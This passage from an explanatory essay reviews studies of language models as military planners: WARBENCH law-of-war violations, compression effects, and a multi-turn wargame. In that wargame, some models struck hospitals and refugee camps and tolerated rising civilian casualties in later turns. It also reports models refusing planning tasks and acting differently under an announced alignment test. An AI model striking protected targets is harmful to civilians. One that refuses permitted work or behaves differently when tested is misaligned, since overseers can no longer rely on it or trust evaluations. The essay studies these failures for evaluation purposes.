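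Refusal is also a bad restraint for a force that has to fight. A planner that refuses nearly a fifth of its tasks leaves officers without help at moments they cannot predict, and its refusals do not make its other plans safer.

Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38%, followed by attacks on protected sites, at 27%. Models that named more of the relevant constraints also complied with more of them, so Li and colleagues attribute most violations to models failing to identify that a rule applied. Using a model's built-in reasoning mode, which works through a problem before answering, reduced violations. This is consistent with the lesson of the de-escalation notes, because these scenarios contained legal problems that a model could find by reasoning.

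WARBENCH also scored the military quality of each plan, including the choice of targets and the protection of one's own forces. The models that broke the law least often also made the best plans. This is encouraging evidence that restraint and fighting ability can go together, but it comes from comparing strong models with weak ones, so it does not show how one model's plans would change if a developer made it more cautious. Three of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also the judges.

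A unit in the field may need a model small enough to run on a laptop. Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B to a quarter of its normal numerical precision, a common way to make a model smaller and faster. The quality of its plans fell by about 40%, from 0.17 to 0.10 on a scale that ends at 1, while its legal compliance fell by about three-quarters, from 31.0% to 7.5%. A force that tested the full model and then deployed the compressed one would therefore overestimate its legal compliance even more than the quality of its plans.

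### Keeping to it over many turns

In WARBENCH, models produce one plan at a time, but Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, followed them through a whole crisis. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played all six countries in 30 simulations of an air conflict. Each simulation lasted 14 turns, and each country could take up to three actions per turn. The 30 possible actions included strikes on military, dual-use (such as bridges and power stations) and civilian targets, with five kinds of each.

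| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 |

Failure to notice a rule does not explain these strikes. The list identified the targets as a hospital, a refugee camp, a religious gathering and so on, and the law forbids attacking such places however large the military advantage. GPT-4o scored 95% on ARMOR 2025, yet it attacked a civilian target in about a third of its simulated wars.

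Such choices were a small share of the models' actions. Six countries with three actions each per turn could take 252 actions over 14 turns, so even Llama's average of 3.47 civilian strikes per war was only about 1.4% of the maximum. A test of single decisions could easily miss a fault this rare, even though it appeared at least once in most of Llama's wars.

Drinkall also measured how much civilian harm the models tolerated. Each type of dual-use or civilian target had a fixed casualty figure based on past attacks, such as 5 for a bridge on a supply route, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. The average per strike on these targets was 16.5 in the first four turns, 20.5 in the middle of the crisis and 27.7 in the last five. All three models had a higher average at the end than at the start. Because the figures did not change, the rise means that the models moved towards targets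 where more civilians would die.

Drinkall doesn't establish why strikes became harsher in later turns. By then the record of attacks and reprisals was longer, which may have made harsher strikes look normal or necessary. If so, as a war goes on, a model becomes less likely to classify a strike as excessive, although the legal standard stays the same.

A limit outside the model would not drift in this way. A casualty threshold of 20 would have sent every attack on a railway station or a civilian site to a higher commander, from the first turn to the last. But it would not have applied to the dual-use strikes below it. Each simulation had roughly 15 to 17 dual-use strikes, and Drinkall's figures do not show how many a lawyer would have found proportionate.

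### How far the results apply

One objection to all these studies is that nothing real is at stake. A model may treat a wargame as a game, and Touchent presented the launch decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked about it directly. Models might therefore be more careful in an actual war, though Chupilkin's experiment with an announced alignment test suggests they might also be less careful. Human wargames have no real stakes either, but armed forces still learn from them, mostly about how a plan can go wrong and seldom about how often it will.

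The design of the tests is a more serious problem. Half of the 30 actions in Drinkall's game were attacks or other uses of force, Payne's rules rewarded escalation, and Touchent made launching the winning move. Jensen and colleagues checked their list of options by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all topics, answers that rejected the list mostly combined the existing options or attached conditions to them, such as backing diplomacy with pressure. A planner limited to fixed options may look more warlike, or more passive, than one that could write its own.

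This is a good reason to distrust the absolute rates, but a weaker reason to dismiss the differences between versions of the same test, because the list of options stays the same when the deadline, language or turn number changes. Real planners will also work from prompts and menus of options that somebody has written. If 50 extra words can halve a model's escalation score, the staff officer who writes the prompt is setting a restraint, perhaps without knowing it.

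Most of the models in these studies are also out of date. The newest are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Li and colleagues tested in January and February 2026. Drinkall's are considerably older. Current models may answer legal questions more accurately and identify more of the constraints in a scenario, but a higher score on a legal exam would not show whether they would also exercise restraint under a deadline or late in a long crisis.

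A government also cannot assume that a test of one version covers the next. Touchent warns that companies may update the models they offer online without notice, so even a result for a named model may not be repeatable. Jensen and colleagues add that a model can behave differently once an organisation supplies its own instructions, documents and tools. The complete planner therefore needs to be tested, and retested after every change.
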